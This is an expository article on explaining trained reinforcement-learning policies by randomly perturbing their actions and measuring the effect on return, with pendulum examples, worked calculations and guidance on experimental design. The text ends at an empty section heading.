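# Finding Why a Reinforcement-Learning Policy Fails by Perturbing Its Actions

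## Policies, returns and the reason to intervene

Action perturbation is a way of finding out why a trained reinforcement-learning system succeeds or fails. An experimenter runs the system, changes some of its actions before they take effect, records every change and measures how the total reward responds. It is a black-box method because the experimenter needs to see only the system's inputs, actions and rewards, not the neural network inside it. It belongs to explainable reinforcement learning, a field in which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers.

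Reinforcement learning trains a program, the *agent*, by trial and error. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent's interaction with its *environment* as a loop. The agent observes the environment and takes an *action*, which changes the environment's *state*. The agent may then receive a *reward*, a number that serves as feedback. Training searches for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected sum of rewards. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network. Perturbation experiments begin after training, when the policy no longer changes.

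### A pendulum and its return

In the Farama Foundation's *Pendulum*, a standard test task from the Gymnasium software library, the agent has to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there by applying torque, a turning force. The state consists of the pendulum's angle and its speed of rotation. The action is a single number, the torque, which must lie between −2 and 2 newton-metres. That is too weak to lift the pendulum straight up from the bottom, so a good policy rocks it back and forth until it has enough momentum. At each step the reward is

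$$r = -(\theta^2 + 0.1\,\dot\theta^2 + 0.001\,a^2)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from upright in radians, $\dot\theta$ the speed of rotation and $a$ the torque. The best possible reward is 0, for a pendulum that stands upright and still with no torque; the worst is about −16.3.

One complete run, from a random starting angle to the end of step 200, is an *episode*. The *return* is the total reward of an episode, or of a stated part of it:

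$$Y = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T$$

Pignatelli and colleagues use a discount factor to shrink later rewards; a factor of 1 gives the plain sum. A pendulum that hangs motionless for all 200 steps receives a reward of $-\pi^2 \approx -9.87$ at each step, so its undiscounted return is about −1,974.

The return ranks policies well enough, but it is a poor guide to what went wrong. One policy may swing the pendulum too weakly, reach the top late and then balance it perfectly. Another may get there quickly, lose its balance at step 150 and need a full turn to recover. Both can finish with the same return. A poor return may also have nothing to do with the policy, because a pendulum that starts at the bottom accumulates more penalty than one that starts near the top, however well the agent acts. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and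 colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that cumulative reward gives only limited insight into how an agent behaves, and presents a method for condensing many perturbed episodes into a single cause.

### Blame among two hundred actions

Splitting the return into its 200 rewards is of limited help in finding which actions caused a failure, because an action affects the return almost entirely by changing the states that follow. The reward formula does penalize torque directly, but the coefficient is so small that even full torque lowers the return by only 0.004 per step, or 0.8 over a whole episode. A push away from the upright position lowers the next few rewards but may bring the pendulum to the top thirty steps later. A low reward at step 160 may result from a push at step 140.

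Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Pignatelli and colleagues trace it to Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". They argue that most decision problems take a long time and give late feedback with little indication of which action caused it, so it is hard to tell a lucky outcome from a well-judged one. In their simplest example, an agent makes a choice at every position in a small maze, but the first choice alone determines whether it reaches the reward. Dividing the credit equally among the moves would give the first too little and the others too much.

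An action's worth is usually measured by its action value, $Q(s,a)$, which is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. The action's advantage is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the expected return from following the policy from state $s$. The action value is defined even for actions the policy never takes, but records of ordinary runs contain no examples of those actions.

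### Why recorded runs mislead

In an invented example, an analyst has the records of 1,000 episodes from one pendulum policy and looks at step 150. In half of them, the pendulum stands still at the top and the policy applies almost no torque. In the other half, a badly judged push some steps earlier has started the pendulum tipping, and the policy applies full torque to correct it. The table gives the average total reward from step 150 to the end of the episode, including for two combinations of pendulum state and torque that never occur in the records.

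| Situation at step 150 | Torque | Reward total to the end | In the records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright and still | Near zero | −5 | Yes |
| Upright and still | Full | −20 | No |
| Tipping | Near zero | −400 | No |
| Tipping | Full | −150 | Yes |

With only the two recorded rows, the analyst sees that full torque goes with a total 145 points lower and may conclude that the policy pushes too hard. If the analyst instead tosses a coin at step 150 of each new episode to impose full torque or almost none, whatever the policy would have done, full torque averages −85 and near-zero torque −202.5. Full torque is therefore 117.5 points better. The tipping was a confounder because it caused both the large torque and the low return. The earlier push caused the failure, and the analyst would find it only by perturbing the earlier steps as well.

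The pattern in the recorded rows is plausible. In one of the pendulum policies that Kekić and colleagues trained, large corrective torques late in the episode were associated with low reward.

Comparing only episodes in the same state can sometimes make the records usable, but both torques must occur in each state. A policy that always gives the same action in the same state supplies only one. If the policy draws its actions at random, the records contain some variation, though mostly around the actions the policy is already most likely to choose.

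Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) demonstrate the same point with real agents in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, a DeepMind technical report. They trained two agents to find a reward pill at one end of a T-shaped maze. In agent A's training, the type of floor, grass or sand, always indicated which side the pill was on, while agent B trained on every combination of floor and side. The researchers first watched both agents in mazes where the floor still indicated the pill's side. Each agent went left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left, and the records showed no difference between them. The researchers then moved the pill independently of the floor. Agent B still went left for a left-hand pill with probability 0.996, but agent A's probability fell to 0.536, close to chance, because it had learned to follow the floor.

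Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, warn that users should not assume a causal relationship where an explanation offers only a correlation. An explanation built only from recorded episodes carries this risk, however complex the model.

### Structural causal models and shifts

The standard language for such questions is the *structural causal model*, a set of equations, one for each variable, that gives the value of the variable from its direct causes and some noise. For a variable $X_l$ the equation is

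$$X_l := f_l(\mathrm{Pa}_l,\, U_l)$$

Here $\mathrm{Pa}_l$ stands for the "parents" of $X_l$, the variables that directly affect it, and $U_l$ stands for the noise, meaning everything relevant that the model leaves out. The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so a change to $X_l$ affects the variables downstream of it but not its parents. Ordinary equations and correlations do not have this direction.

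An episode fits this form because each state leads to an action, and the state and action together lead to the next state and reward. For the pendulum with a deterministic policy $\pi$, the equation for the torque at step $t$ is $A_t := \pi(S_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state.

An *intervention* replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the rest as they were. The most drastic version, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as $do(A_t = a)$, throws the policy's equation out and puts a constant in its place, as the coin toss did above. Kekić and colleagues use a gentler one, the *shift intervention*, which keeps the original equation and adds a chosen amount $i_l$ to the result:

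$$X_l := f_l(\mathrm{Pa}_l,\, U_l) + i_l$$

For the pendulum, the shift intervention gives $A_t := \pi(S_t) + \delta A_t$. If the policy outputs a torque of 0.5 and the shift is 0.2, the environment receives 0.7. The policy still responds to the state at this step and every later one, and the experimenter only adds a shift to its output.

Kekić and colleagues draw the shift $\delta A_t$ at random from a normal distribution centred on zero, independently of the state. The shift therefore cannot be a reaction to an earlier mistake. If episodes with a positive shift at step 150 have higher average returns than chance would explain, the shift caused the difference. Medical researchers randomise treatment for the same reason. The torque that the environment carries out is the policy's output plus the shift, so it still depends on the policy's reaction to the state, and comparing returns against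 it would bring the confounding back. The analyst has to compare returns against the shift alone, so the experimenter must record it.

Déletang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of question that one can ask of a causal model, which the pendulum illustrates. An associational question is how likely a low return is among episodes where the torque at step 150 was large. An interventional question is how likely a low return is when the experimenter makes that torque large. A counterfactual question is what the return would have been with a small torque in a particular episode where the torque was large and the return low. The experimenter can answer the first from recorded runs and the second, on average over many episodes, with randomised shifts. In a simulator, the experimenter can also answer the third by rewinding the episode to step 150, keeping the same random seed (the number that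 fixes every chance event in the run) and playing it forward with another torque.

### Where to disturb the system

An experimenter can disturb more than the agent's actions. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than sixty tasks for testing how well agents withstand disturbance, and it includes a formula for each kind. When the observation is disturbed, the agent receives $\tilde s_t = D_s(s_t)$ instead of the true state $s_t$ and acts on that. When the action is disturbed, the agent selects $a_t$ but the environment carries out $\tilde a_t = D_a(a_t)$. When the environment is disturbed, the rules for the next state and the reward differ from the ones the designers intended, as when a simulated robot's torso is lengthened from 0.3 to 0.5. The benchmark also includes disturbances to the reward the agent observes, which affect an agent that is still learning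 but not a finished policy.

An experimenter with access to the network could also alter its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its internal activity while it runs. Déletang and colleagues mention the possibility of intervening directly on an agent's internal state, though they limited their own work to the environment and behaviour.

These experiments test different things. Giving the policy a false reading of the pendulum's angle shows how it uses its inputs, but any loss of return depends on both how far the policy's output moved and how much that movement mattered. Making the pendulum heavier shows whether the skill carries over to new conditions. Changing the weights produces a different policy, which may act differently in every state at once, so a drop in return is hard to trace to any one moment. Changing the action leaves both the policy and the physics as they were.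 Pignatelli and colleagues call the action the agent's interface with the environment, and this is the reason to intervene there. The agent affects the return only through its actions, so changing an action and measuring the return directly tests how much the agent's behavior matters.

Perturbing only the actions can miss why an agent chose them, as in the T-maze. Forcing agent A to turn the other way would reveal that wrong turns lose the pill, but not that the agent was following the floor. The researchers discovered that only because they changed the maze.

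Gu and colleagues also disturb actions, but they do so to model a faulty motor or an imprecise actuator and measure how much performance the agent loses. Someone who wants an explanation disturbs actions in the same way, records the disturbances, and then checks which ones raised or lowered the return.

### Explaining an action, the training or the whole policy

Milani and colleagues sort explanations of reinforcement learning by the part of the agent they address. Feature-importance methods identify what in the current state led to a single action, for instance by blurring patches of a video-game image and watching how the policy's output changes. "Learning process and MDP" methods explain behaviour through training or the structure of the task. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a formal description of a task in terms of states, actions and rewards. One method in this group finds the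 training experiences whose removal would most change the agent's estimates of value. Policy-level methods describe long-term behaviour, often by grouping many states into a few abstract ones. Kekić and colleagues place their work at this level because it condenses the states and actions of whole episodes into one variable.

Other surveys divide the field differently. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use four levels: features, states, training data and models. *SPOTting the Future* (2026) adopts the same four. The state level includes methods that search an episode for its critical steps. One of these, StateMask, trains a second network to find the unimportant steps, where replacing the agent's actions with random ones affects the final reward least. Saulières finds no agreed classification in the field and groups methods by whether they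 explain a policy, a sequence of steps or an action.

The disagreement affects anyone searching the literature. EDGE, a method that predicts an episode's final reward and marks the time steps that contributed most to it, appears under "learning process and MDP" in Milani and colleagues' survey, under states in Cheng and colleagues', and under sequences in Saulières's. Perturbation methods also fall into different categories. Those that look for decisive moments within an episode fit best among explanations of sequences, the smallest of Saulières's three groups, with only 13 works. Those that learn a single summary from many episodes belong with explanations of whole policies.

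## Choosing what to change, how much and how often

Explanations of single moments and of whole policies can start from the same kind of perturbed episodes. Before collecting them, the experimenter has to decide how to change the policy's chosen action, by how much, at which steps and in how many episodes. These decisions limit what anyone can conclude from the records.

### Ways to change an action

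When the action is a number or a list of numbers, the simplest change is to add Gaussian noise (random values from a normal distribution). Kekić and colleagues apply this change, called a shift intervention, to the pendulum's torque. It shows whether the return would rise or fall if the policy pushed a little harder in one direction at a given moment. Positive and negative shifts at the same step can have opposite effects, so the results can suggest how to correct the action as well as when.

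Limits on the action can cancel some or all of a perturbation. *MSK-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling a simulated human body through its muscles, adds Gaussian noise to actions that lie between −1 and 1, then clips the result by moving any value outside that range to the nearest limit. If a pendulum policy already applies the maximum torque of 2, clipping removes a random shift of 0.5 entirely but leaves a shift of −0.5 intact. Because the shift that remains after clipping depends on the state, the analyst should compare returns against the shift as drawn, before clipping. The analysis will then understate the effect of shifts at steps where the policy often acts at the limit.

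Moves on a grid have no "a little harder". For such discrete actions, the experimenter can replace the policy's choice with a random one, with probability $p$. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, do this in grid worlds, small maps of squares with cliffs or traps. If a deterministic policy would choose action $a^*$ in state $s$, and there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, the resulting policy is

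$$\pi_p(a^* \mid s) = 1 - p, \qquad \pi_p(a \mid s) = \frac{p}{|\mathcal{A}| - 1} \quad \text{for } a \neq a^*$$

Their grids have five actions. At $p = 0.8$ each action has probability 0.2, so the agent moves completely at random. Above 0.8 the policy's own choice would become the least likely action, and the researchers stop there. If the policy itself draws its actions at random, with probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$, the same rule gives

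$$\pi_p(a \mid s) = (1-p)\,\pi(a \mid s) + p\,\frac{1 - \pi(a \mid s)}{|\mathcal{A}| - 1}$$

An experimenter could also draw the substitute from all five actions, including the original one. A fifth of the substitutions would then change nothing, so $p = 0.5$ would be equivalent to $p = 0.4$ in the formulas above. Comparing values of $p$ between studies therefore requires knowing which rule each one used.

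Random substitution shows how much the return depends on the policy making its own choice at a given moment. To learn which alternative would have been better, the experimenter also has to record each substitute and collect enough examples of it.

A random action may be far worse than anything a sensible controller would do, so a large drop in return does not necessarily mean that the policy's choice was skilful. A *default action*, such as repeating the last action or applying no torque, is a less extreme comparison. If the return stays the same with the default, the decision at that step needed little skill. The result depends on the default. For example, zero torque does no harm to a pendulum standing still at the top, but it adds no momentum to one hanging at the bottom.

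The experimenter can also scale the action. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) does this with a policy that controls a simulated object-fetching robot from observations and written instructions. It multiplies each commanded movement by a random gain $g$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 and clipped to $[0.2, 1.8]$, so a typical movement is about 10% too long or too short. Scaling tests how much the outcome depends on the size of the policy's movements. It has no effect on steps where the policy commanded no movement, because any gain multiplied by zero is zero, and it is not applied to the robot's discrete pick-up and drop commands. The extra movement, $(g-1)a$, depends on the policy's action $a$, so the analyst should compare outcomes against $g$ rather than the extra movement.

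For policies that choose among discrete actions, Kekić and colleagues suggest a further option, which they did not test: perturbing the continuous parameters from which the policy samples its action. Such a policy usually computes a score $z_a$ for each action and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax formula. Adding a shift $\delta_a$ to each score gives

$$\pi_\delta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a + \delta_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b + \delta_b}}$$

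Suppose a policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Lowering the first action's logit by 1 reduces its probability to about 0.77, but if it had started at 0.999, the same shift would only reduce it to 0.997. Shifting logits can test whether the return would improve if the policy leaned more towards one action. It mostly affects decisions that were already close, so an experimenter who relies on it will rarely see the alternatives to a confident mistake. It also requires access to the logits, which a strict black-box method does not have.

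*CLAW* (2026) applies continuous noise to discrete actions. Its policy plays Crafter, a survival game, and outputs 32 numbers that represent an action. The researchers blend these numbers with random ones, with a weight between 0 and 1 on the random part, then carry out the game action whose stored representation is nearest to the result. A small weight may leave the nearest action unchanged, so anyone using this method to explain a policy should record the action the game received as well as the noise.

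### Setting the strength

The same amount of noise can be strong in one system and weak in another. A standard deviation of 0.1 is 5% of the range of an action between −1 and 1, but only 2.5% of the range of the pendulum's torque. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that noise on actions and noise on observations are not necessarily equally strong when their standard deviations are equal. It makes more sense to set the noise level by its effect on the return.

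Kekić and colleagues run the policy at a series of noise levels, plot average return against the standard deviation $\sigma$, and pick the level at which performance begins to drop clearly. They want noise strong enough to produce a measurable signal but weak enough to preserve the policy's main patterns of behaviour.

A short calculation shows why such a level often exists. For small shifts $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$, the return is approximately

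$$Y \approx Y_0 + \sum_t g_t\,\delta_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t,u} h_{tu}\,\delta_t\,\delta_u$$

where $Y_0$ is the return without shifts, $g_t$ is the change in return per unit of shift at step $t$, and the $h_{tu}$ describe how the effects curve and combine. Each shift is independent and as likely to be positive as negative, so the $g_t$ terms cancel on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y] \approx \mathbb{E}[Y_0] + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 \sum_t h_{tt}$$

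A well-trained policy is usually near a peak, where large shifts in either direction lower the return. The sum of the $h_{tt}$ is then negative, and the curve starts flat and bends downwards. Halving the noise cuts the average loss to a quarter but only halves the effect of an individual shift, $g_t\delta_t$. Just before the curve falls, average performance has barely changed, but the returns of individual episodes already contain information about which shifts helped, so a flat curve does not prove that the actions are unimportant.

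If the noise added to the actions is too weak, other sources of variation in the return hide its effects. In the pendulum, the starting angle alone can change the return by hundreds of points. An analyst may then mistake chance patterns for causes or conclude that no step matters. Kekić and colleagues found that weaker interventions made the true cause harder to recover in artificial causal models.

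If the noise is too strong, the episodes no longer represent the policy's normal behaviour. A pendulum that keeps getting knocked off balance spends the episode recovering, often in states the policy would rarely reach on its own and had little chance to learn about. The explanation would then describe how the policy copes with constant knocks. Clipping makes this worse. With $\sigma = 10$, the pendulum receives full torque in a direction set by the noise at about 70% of steps, whatever the policy chooses.

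In some tasks, the average return can fall only slightly as action noise increases. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) uses hospital records to simulate the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agent chooses among 25 combinations of drug and fluid doses, and the return is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. The best policy achieves an average return of 0.88, and completely random actions still achieve 0.78. Detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 110 simulated patients per policy. Detecting a drop from 0.88 to 0.87, as might occur when the return first starts to fall, takes about 8,700 at each noise level.

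The sepsis environment gives a treatment the average effect of the treatments doctors did use in a state when the records contain too few examples of that treatment there. Two substitutions recorded under different names may therefore be the same intervention.

Deciding where a curve clearly begins to fall is partly a matter of judgement, so an analyst can repeat the analysis at half and double the chosen strength and check whether the same steps still matter.

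### Which steps to perturb and which rewards to count

In the pendulum study, Kekić and colleagues perturb only the first 75 of the 200 steps and count only the rewards that come afterwards:

$$Y = \sum_{t=76}^{200} R_t$$

This means that all the shifts happen before the rewards they might explain. The shifts can affect $Y$ only through the pendulum's angle and speed when the disturbance ends. The policy then acts undisturbed, and $Y$ measures how well it does from there.

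The window has no shifts after step 75, so the experiment provides no randomised evidence about what a different torque at step 150 would have done. Ending the window early gives the effects time to develop, but it also gives the policy time to correct them. Ending it late leaves few rewards to measure after the last shifts. With a longer window, the analyst also has to estimate the effects of more shifts from the same number of episodes.

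The table-tennis task gives a non-zero reward only at the end of an episode, so there is no part of the return to choose. Episodes typically end between steps 90 and 100 if the racket hits the ball, and between steps 125 and 135 if it misses. The method needs episodes of equal length, so Kekić and colleagues fill the remaining steps up to 150 with zeros. The record can therefore reveal the outcome, because non-zero entries at step 115 usually mean that the robot missed. Patterns that late in the record may be a consequence of the miss.

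The experimenter also has to decide whether to draw a new perturbation at every step or keep one for a whole episode. Nguyen and colleagues drew a new gain for each step and type of movement in one condition, and kept the gains fixed throughout the episode in the other, as with a badly calibrated motor. Over 100 equal movements, independent 10% errors mostly cancel and leave the total distance about 1% off, whereas a fixed 10% error leaves it 10% off.

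Their robot completed 58.1% of 172 tasks without scaling, 54.9% with new gains at each step and 55.2% with fixed gains. With 172 runs, the standard error of each rate is about 3.8 percentage points, so these drops could be due to chance. The average safety cost, which the simulator calculates from unsafe events, rose from 3.63 to 3.94 with changing gains and to 4.72 with fixed ones. The researchers tested only one noise level, so we cannot tell from their results at what level performance would clearly begin to fall.

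Perturbing only in states that look important would require fewer episodes, but the experimenter must still randomise within those states. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) train simulated walking robots alongside a recovery controller, which takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region. For the four-legged Ant robot, 8.7% of these takeovers end in a fall. An analyst who compared steps with and without a takeover could wrongly blame the controller for the falls, because it acts only when the robot is already at risk of falling. Measuring the controller's effect would require withholding it at random on some of the occasions when the robot leaves the safe region.

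### New sequences or more repeats

Kekić and colleagues draw a sequence of shifts in advance, then replay it in many episodes, each with new randomness such as a different starting angle. In both robot-control studies, they used 100 episodes for each of 100,000 sequences. A single episode's return depends on both the shifts and chance, and averaging over repeats reduces the effect of chance. Their method also requires an estimate of how much returns vary under each sequence, which takes more than one episode.

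With a fixed number of episodes, more repeats mean fewer sequences. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of returns among episodes with the same sequence, and $\tau$ the standard deviation among the true averages of different sequences. With $N$ sequences and $n$ episodes of each, the standard error of one sequence's average return is $s/\sqrt{n}$. The analyst can estimate the effect of a shift at one particular step by comparing the sequence averages with the shifts at that step. For a shift of one standard deviation, the standard error of that effect is approximately

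$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + s^2/n}{N}}$$

In a hypothetical pendulum experiment with 10,000 episodes, $s$ is 300 points and $\tau$ is 50 points. If all 75 perturbed steps matter equally, shifting the action at any one of them by one standard deviation changes the return by $50/\sqrt{75}$, or about 5.8 points.

| Sequences | Episodes of each | Standard error of one sequence's average | Standard error of one step's effect |
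|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 30 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 95 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 300 | 3.0 |

With 100 sequences, the error in the estimate of a step's effect is as large as the effect itself. Using a new sequence in every episode gives the most precise estimate, but the analyst cannot tell whether any one sequence reliably causes failure. Repeating each sequence ten times loses little precision and gives some information about the spread. None of these designs estimates a single step's effect well, which is one reason such studies need so many episodes.

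Repeats of one sequence contain the same shifts, so they should not count as independent evidence of the shifts' effects. Nguyen and colleagues handle a similar problem by averaging each task's four perturbed runs before comparing control methods, which reduces 688 runs to 172 independent cases. They also use the same random gains for every method, so that no method gets an easier draw.

### Robustness sweeps and diagnosis

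In a *robustness sweep*, researchers run the policy at several noise levels and report a score for each. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* discusses a sweep from the Robust Gymnasium benchmark, in which an agent trained without noise controls HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. During evaluation, the researchers added Gaussian noise to the agent's actions, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.15. Performance fell more at 0.15. At both levels, action noise reduced performance less than observation noise of the same standard deviation, but its effect grew more between 0.10 and 0.15 than that of observation noise.

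*MSK-Bench* also tests agents on disturbances they did not train with. Baur and colleagues instead retrain a policy for each level of random action substitution, because they want to know whether a reward function learned from simulated human feedback still works when some actions are replaced at random. Each point on their curve comes from a different policy. Such a curve can stay high because the new policies have adapted, for example by keeping further from a cliff, even if the original policy would have fallen, so an experimenter who wants to explain a particular policy has to keep it fixed.

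A sweep also discards the individual shifts. The taxonomy treats action noise as a change in the environment's transition probabilities, the chances of reaching each next state $s'$ from state $s$ after action $a$. If $a$ is the policy's action before the noise, the new probabilities are

$$p_\sigma(s' \mid s, a) = \int p(s' \mid s, a + \delta)\, \mathcal{N}(\delta;\, 0, \sigma^2)\, d\delta$$

The integral averages over all possible shifts, so its result does not depend on $\delta$. A sweep estimates the average return at each noise level, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \sigma]$. A *diagnosis* records every shift and estimates $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \delta_1, \dots, \delta_n]$, the average return given those shifts. Averaging this estimate over all the random sequences of shifts gives $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \sigma]$, so an analyst can calculate a sweep's scores from a diagnostic record but cannot recover the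 record from the scores.

Suppose two pendulum policies each lose 100 points on average at $\sigma = 0.5$. One loses almost all of them when shifts between steps 30 and 40 weaken a crucial swing. The other loses about one point at each of 100 steps because it balances poorly. A sweep gives both policies the same score, but the analyst can see from the recorded shifts that the first needs work on one swing and the second on its balance throughout.

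## How a changed action reaches the return

A diagnostic record pairs the shifts in each episode with the return that followed. What an analyst can learn from these pairs depends on how a shift affects the rest of the episode. A task with three steps is short enough to work through by hand.

### A three-step example

An agent moves along a line, starting at $x = 1$. At each of three steps, its policy chooses the action $a = -0.5x + 0.1$, the new position is $x + a$, and the reward is minus the square of the new position. The best policy is $a = -x$, which reaches 0 in one step and stays there, for a return of 0. The agent's policy has two faults. Its $-0.5x$ term covers only half the distance to 0, and its offset of 0.1 pushes the agent to the right at every step.

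The table gives the results of running this policy unchanged, with 0.1 added to its first action, and with 0.1 subtracted from it.

| Shift to the first action | Positions | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | −0.610 |
| +0.1 | 0.7, 0.45, 0.325 | −0.798 |
| −0.1 | 0.5, 0.35, 0.275 | −0.448 |

Between the last two rows, the shift differs by 0.2 and the return by 0.35, so the return falls by 1.75 for each unit of shift. This is the slope at the first step, $g_1 = -1.75$. The two shifted returns average −0.623, which is 0.013 below the undisturbed −0.61 because of curvature. The shift to the right lowers the return slightly more than the shift to the left raises it.

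With shifts at all three steps, the return is

$$Y = -0.61 - 1.75\,\delta_1 - 1.1\,\delta_2 - 0.6\,\delta_3 - 1.3125\,\delta_1^2 - 1.25\,\delta_2^2 - \delta_3^2 - 1.25\,\delta_1\delta_2 - 0.5\,\delta_1\delta_3 - \delta_2\delta_3$$

The formula has the same form as the small-shift approximation, but it is exact here because the rewards are quadratic. The terms with a single $\delta$ contain the slopes, and the terms with squares or products of $\delta$s make up the curvature term.

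The products matter when using the slopes to repair the policy. Removing the offset of 0.1 shifts every action by −0.1. The three slopes add up to −3.45, so alone they predict a gain of 0.345. The curvature term reduces this by 0.063, so the actual gain is 0.282 and the return rises to −0.328. Almost half of the 0.063 reduction comes from the products, because correcting the second action helps less once the first has brought the agent closer to 0.

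### The slope as a property of the action value

In most tasks the starting state and other events vary by chance, so episodes with identical shifts have different returns. The analyst therefore works with the average return for a given sequence of shifts. To find the slope at step $t$, set every other shift to zero. Up to step $t$ the episode runs as usual, so the agent reaches each state $S_t$ as often as it normally does. It then carries out the action $\pi(S_t) + \delta_t$ and follows its policy from there. Its expected return from that point is, by definition, the action value $Q_t$. The subscript is there because the value depends on how many steps remain. The shift cannot affect rewards before step $t$, so

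$$g_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\left.\frac{\partial Q_t(S_t, a)}{\partial a}\right|_{a = \pi(S_t)}\right]$$

$g_t$ is the slope of the action value at the action the policy chooses, averaged over the states the policy reaches at step $t$. If the analyst counts only some of the rewards, as Kekić and colleagues do with the pendulum, $Q_t$ must include only those rewards.

Training algorithms use the same quantity. In *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019) write the effect of a policy's weights on its expected cost as a sum over steps. Each term multiplies the slope of the action value by how much a small change in the weights would move the action. Training requires both factors, but an analyst who wants an explanation can use the slope alone, which requires no access to the weights.

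### Estimating the slope from recorded noise

Perturbing one step at a time would be slow, but independent noise makes it possible to perturb all the steps at once and separate their effects afterwards. The estimate is the covariance between the return and the recorded shift, divided by the variance of the noise:

$$g_t \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y, \delta_t)}{\sigma^2}$$

To see why this works in the example, we multiply the formula for $Y$ by $\delta_1$ and average over many episodes. The constant term vanishes because $\delta_1$ averages zero, and the linear terms in $\delta_2$ and $\delta_3$ vanish because those shifts are independent of $\delta_1$. The squares and products give averages such as $\mathbb{E}[\delta_1^3]$ or $\mathbb{E}[\delta_1^2\delta_2]$, which are zero for independent noise that is symmetric around zero. Only $-1.75\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_1^2] = -1.75\,\sigma^2$ remains,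 and dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives the slope.

The shifts must be independent across steps. If the experimenter draws one shift and keeps it for the whole episode, the same calculation gives −3.45, the sum of the three slopes, and the record contains no information about how much each step contributed.

For returns that are not quadratic, a property of the normal distribution gives a slightly different result. The derivative of the normal density $\varphi$ is $\varphi'(\delta) = -(\delta/\sigma^2)\,\varphi(\delta)$, so integration by parts gives, for any smooth function $f$ that does not grow too fast,

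$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\delta f(\delta)]}{\sigma^2} = -\int f(\delta)\,\varphi'(\delta)\,d\delta = \mathbb{E}[f'(\delta)]$$

The estimate is therefore the average slope over all the shifts the experimenter might have drawn, which may differ from the slope at the policy's own action. If the return also contained a term $k\delta^3$, the estimate would be $g + 3k\sigma^2$. With strong noise and a large $k$ opposite in sign to $g$, the estimate could even have the wrong sign.

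Weaker noise reduces the error from averaging over nearby actions but makes the estimate less precise. Vemula and colleagues analyse an estimate made by perturbing the action at one randomly chosen step, letting the policy continue, then multiplying the total from that step on by the direction of the perturbation and dividing by its size. For a shift of +0.1 at the first step of the example, this gives −0.798/0.1, or −7.98. For −0.1 it gives +4.48. The two values average −1.75, as they should. Shifts of 0.01 give −62.8 and +59.3, which also average −1.75, but the analyst would need far more episodes to estimate that average from random draws. Vemula and colleagues show that as the noise shrinks to zero, the averaging error disappears but the variance of the estimate grows without limit.

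The covariance subtracts the average return before multiplying. This removes the scatter from the example, where only the shift varies. In a task with random starts, much of the scatter remains, and making the noise ten times weaker makes the standard error of the slope about ten times larger.

Running the episode twice from the same state, once with the shift and once with its opposite, would cancel most of the chance variation. An analyst can do this in a simulator that can save and restore its state. Vemula and colleagues rule it out for their training method because two separate runs in a random environment need not reach the same state at step $t$.

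Perturbing actions takes more samples when episodes are long. Vemula and colleagues prove that the number of samples their procedure needs to train a policy to a given standard has an upper limit that grows with the fourth power of the episode length. In their experiments with two simulated robots, Swimmer and HalfCheetah, perturbing actions gave better policies than perturbing the policy's weights when episodes were short, and worse ones when they were long. A diagnosis does not have to improve the policy, so these results do not apply to it directly.

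### What the average loss measures

As in the approximation for small shifts, the slopes cancel out of the average return, which in the example is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = -0.61 - (1.3125 + 1.25 + 1)\,\sigma^2$$

Under noise with $\sigma = 0.1$, the policy's return falls by 0.036 on average. Removing the policy's offset of 0.1 would raise its return without noise from −0.61 to −0.328, but the loss under noise would stay the same. The best policy, $a = -x$, loses nearly as much, 0.030. The average loss under noise therefore measures how precise each action must be for the given task and policy, and we can infer almost nothing from it about how far the policy is from the best one.

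Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues prove an exact version of this relationship in *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies* (2018). They define the smoothed action value as the expected return when the agent draws its next action from a normal distribution centred on $a$ and then follows its policy. The smoothed value's derivative with respect to that distribution's variance equals half its second derivative with respect to $a$. In the example, the second derivative at the first step is −2.625, so each unit of variance in the first shift lowers the expected return by 1.3125. Nachum and colleagues use the result to adjust how widely a learning agent varies its actions. In a diagnosis, the effect of noise on the average return therefore contains information about curvature at any strength of noise, not only when shifts are small.

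### What a non-zero slope reveals

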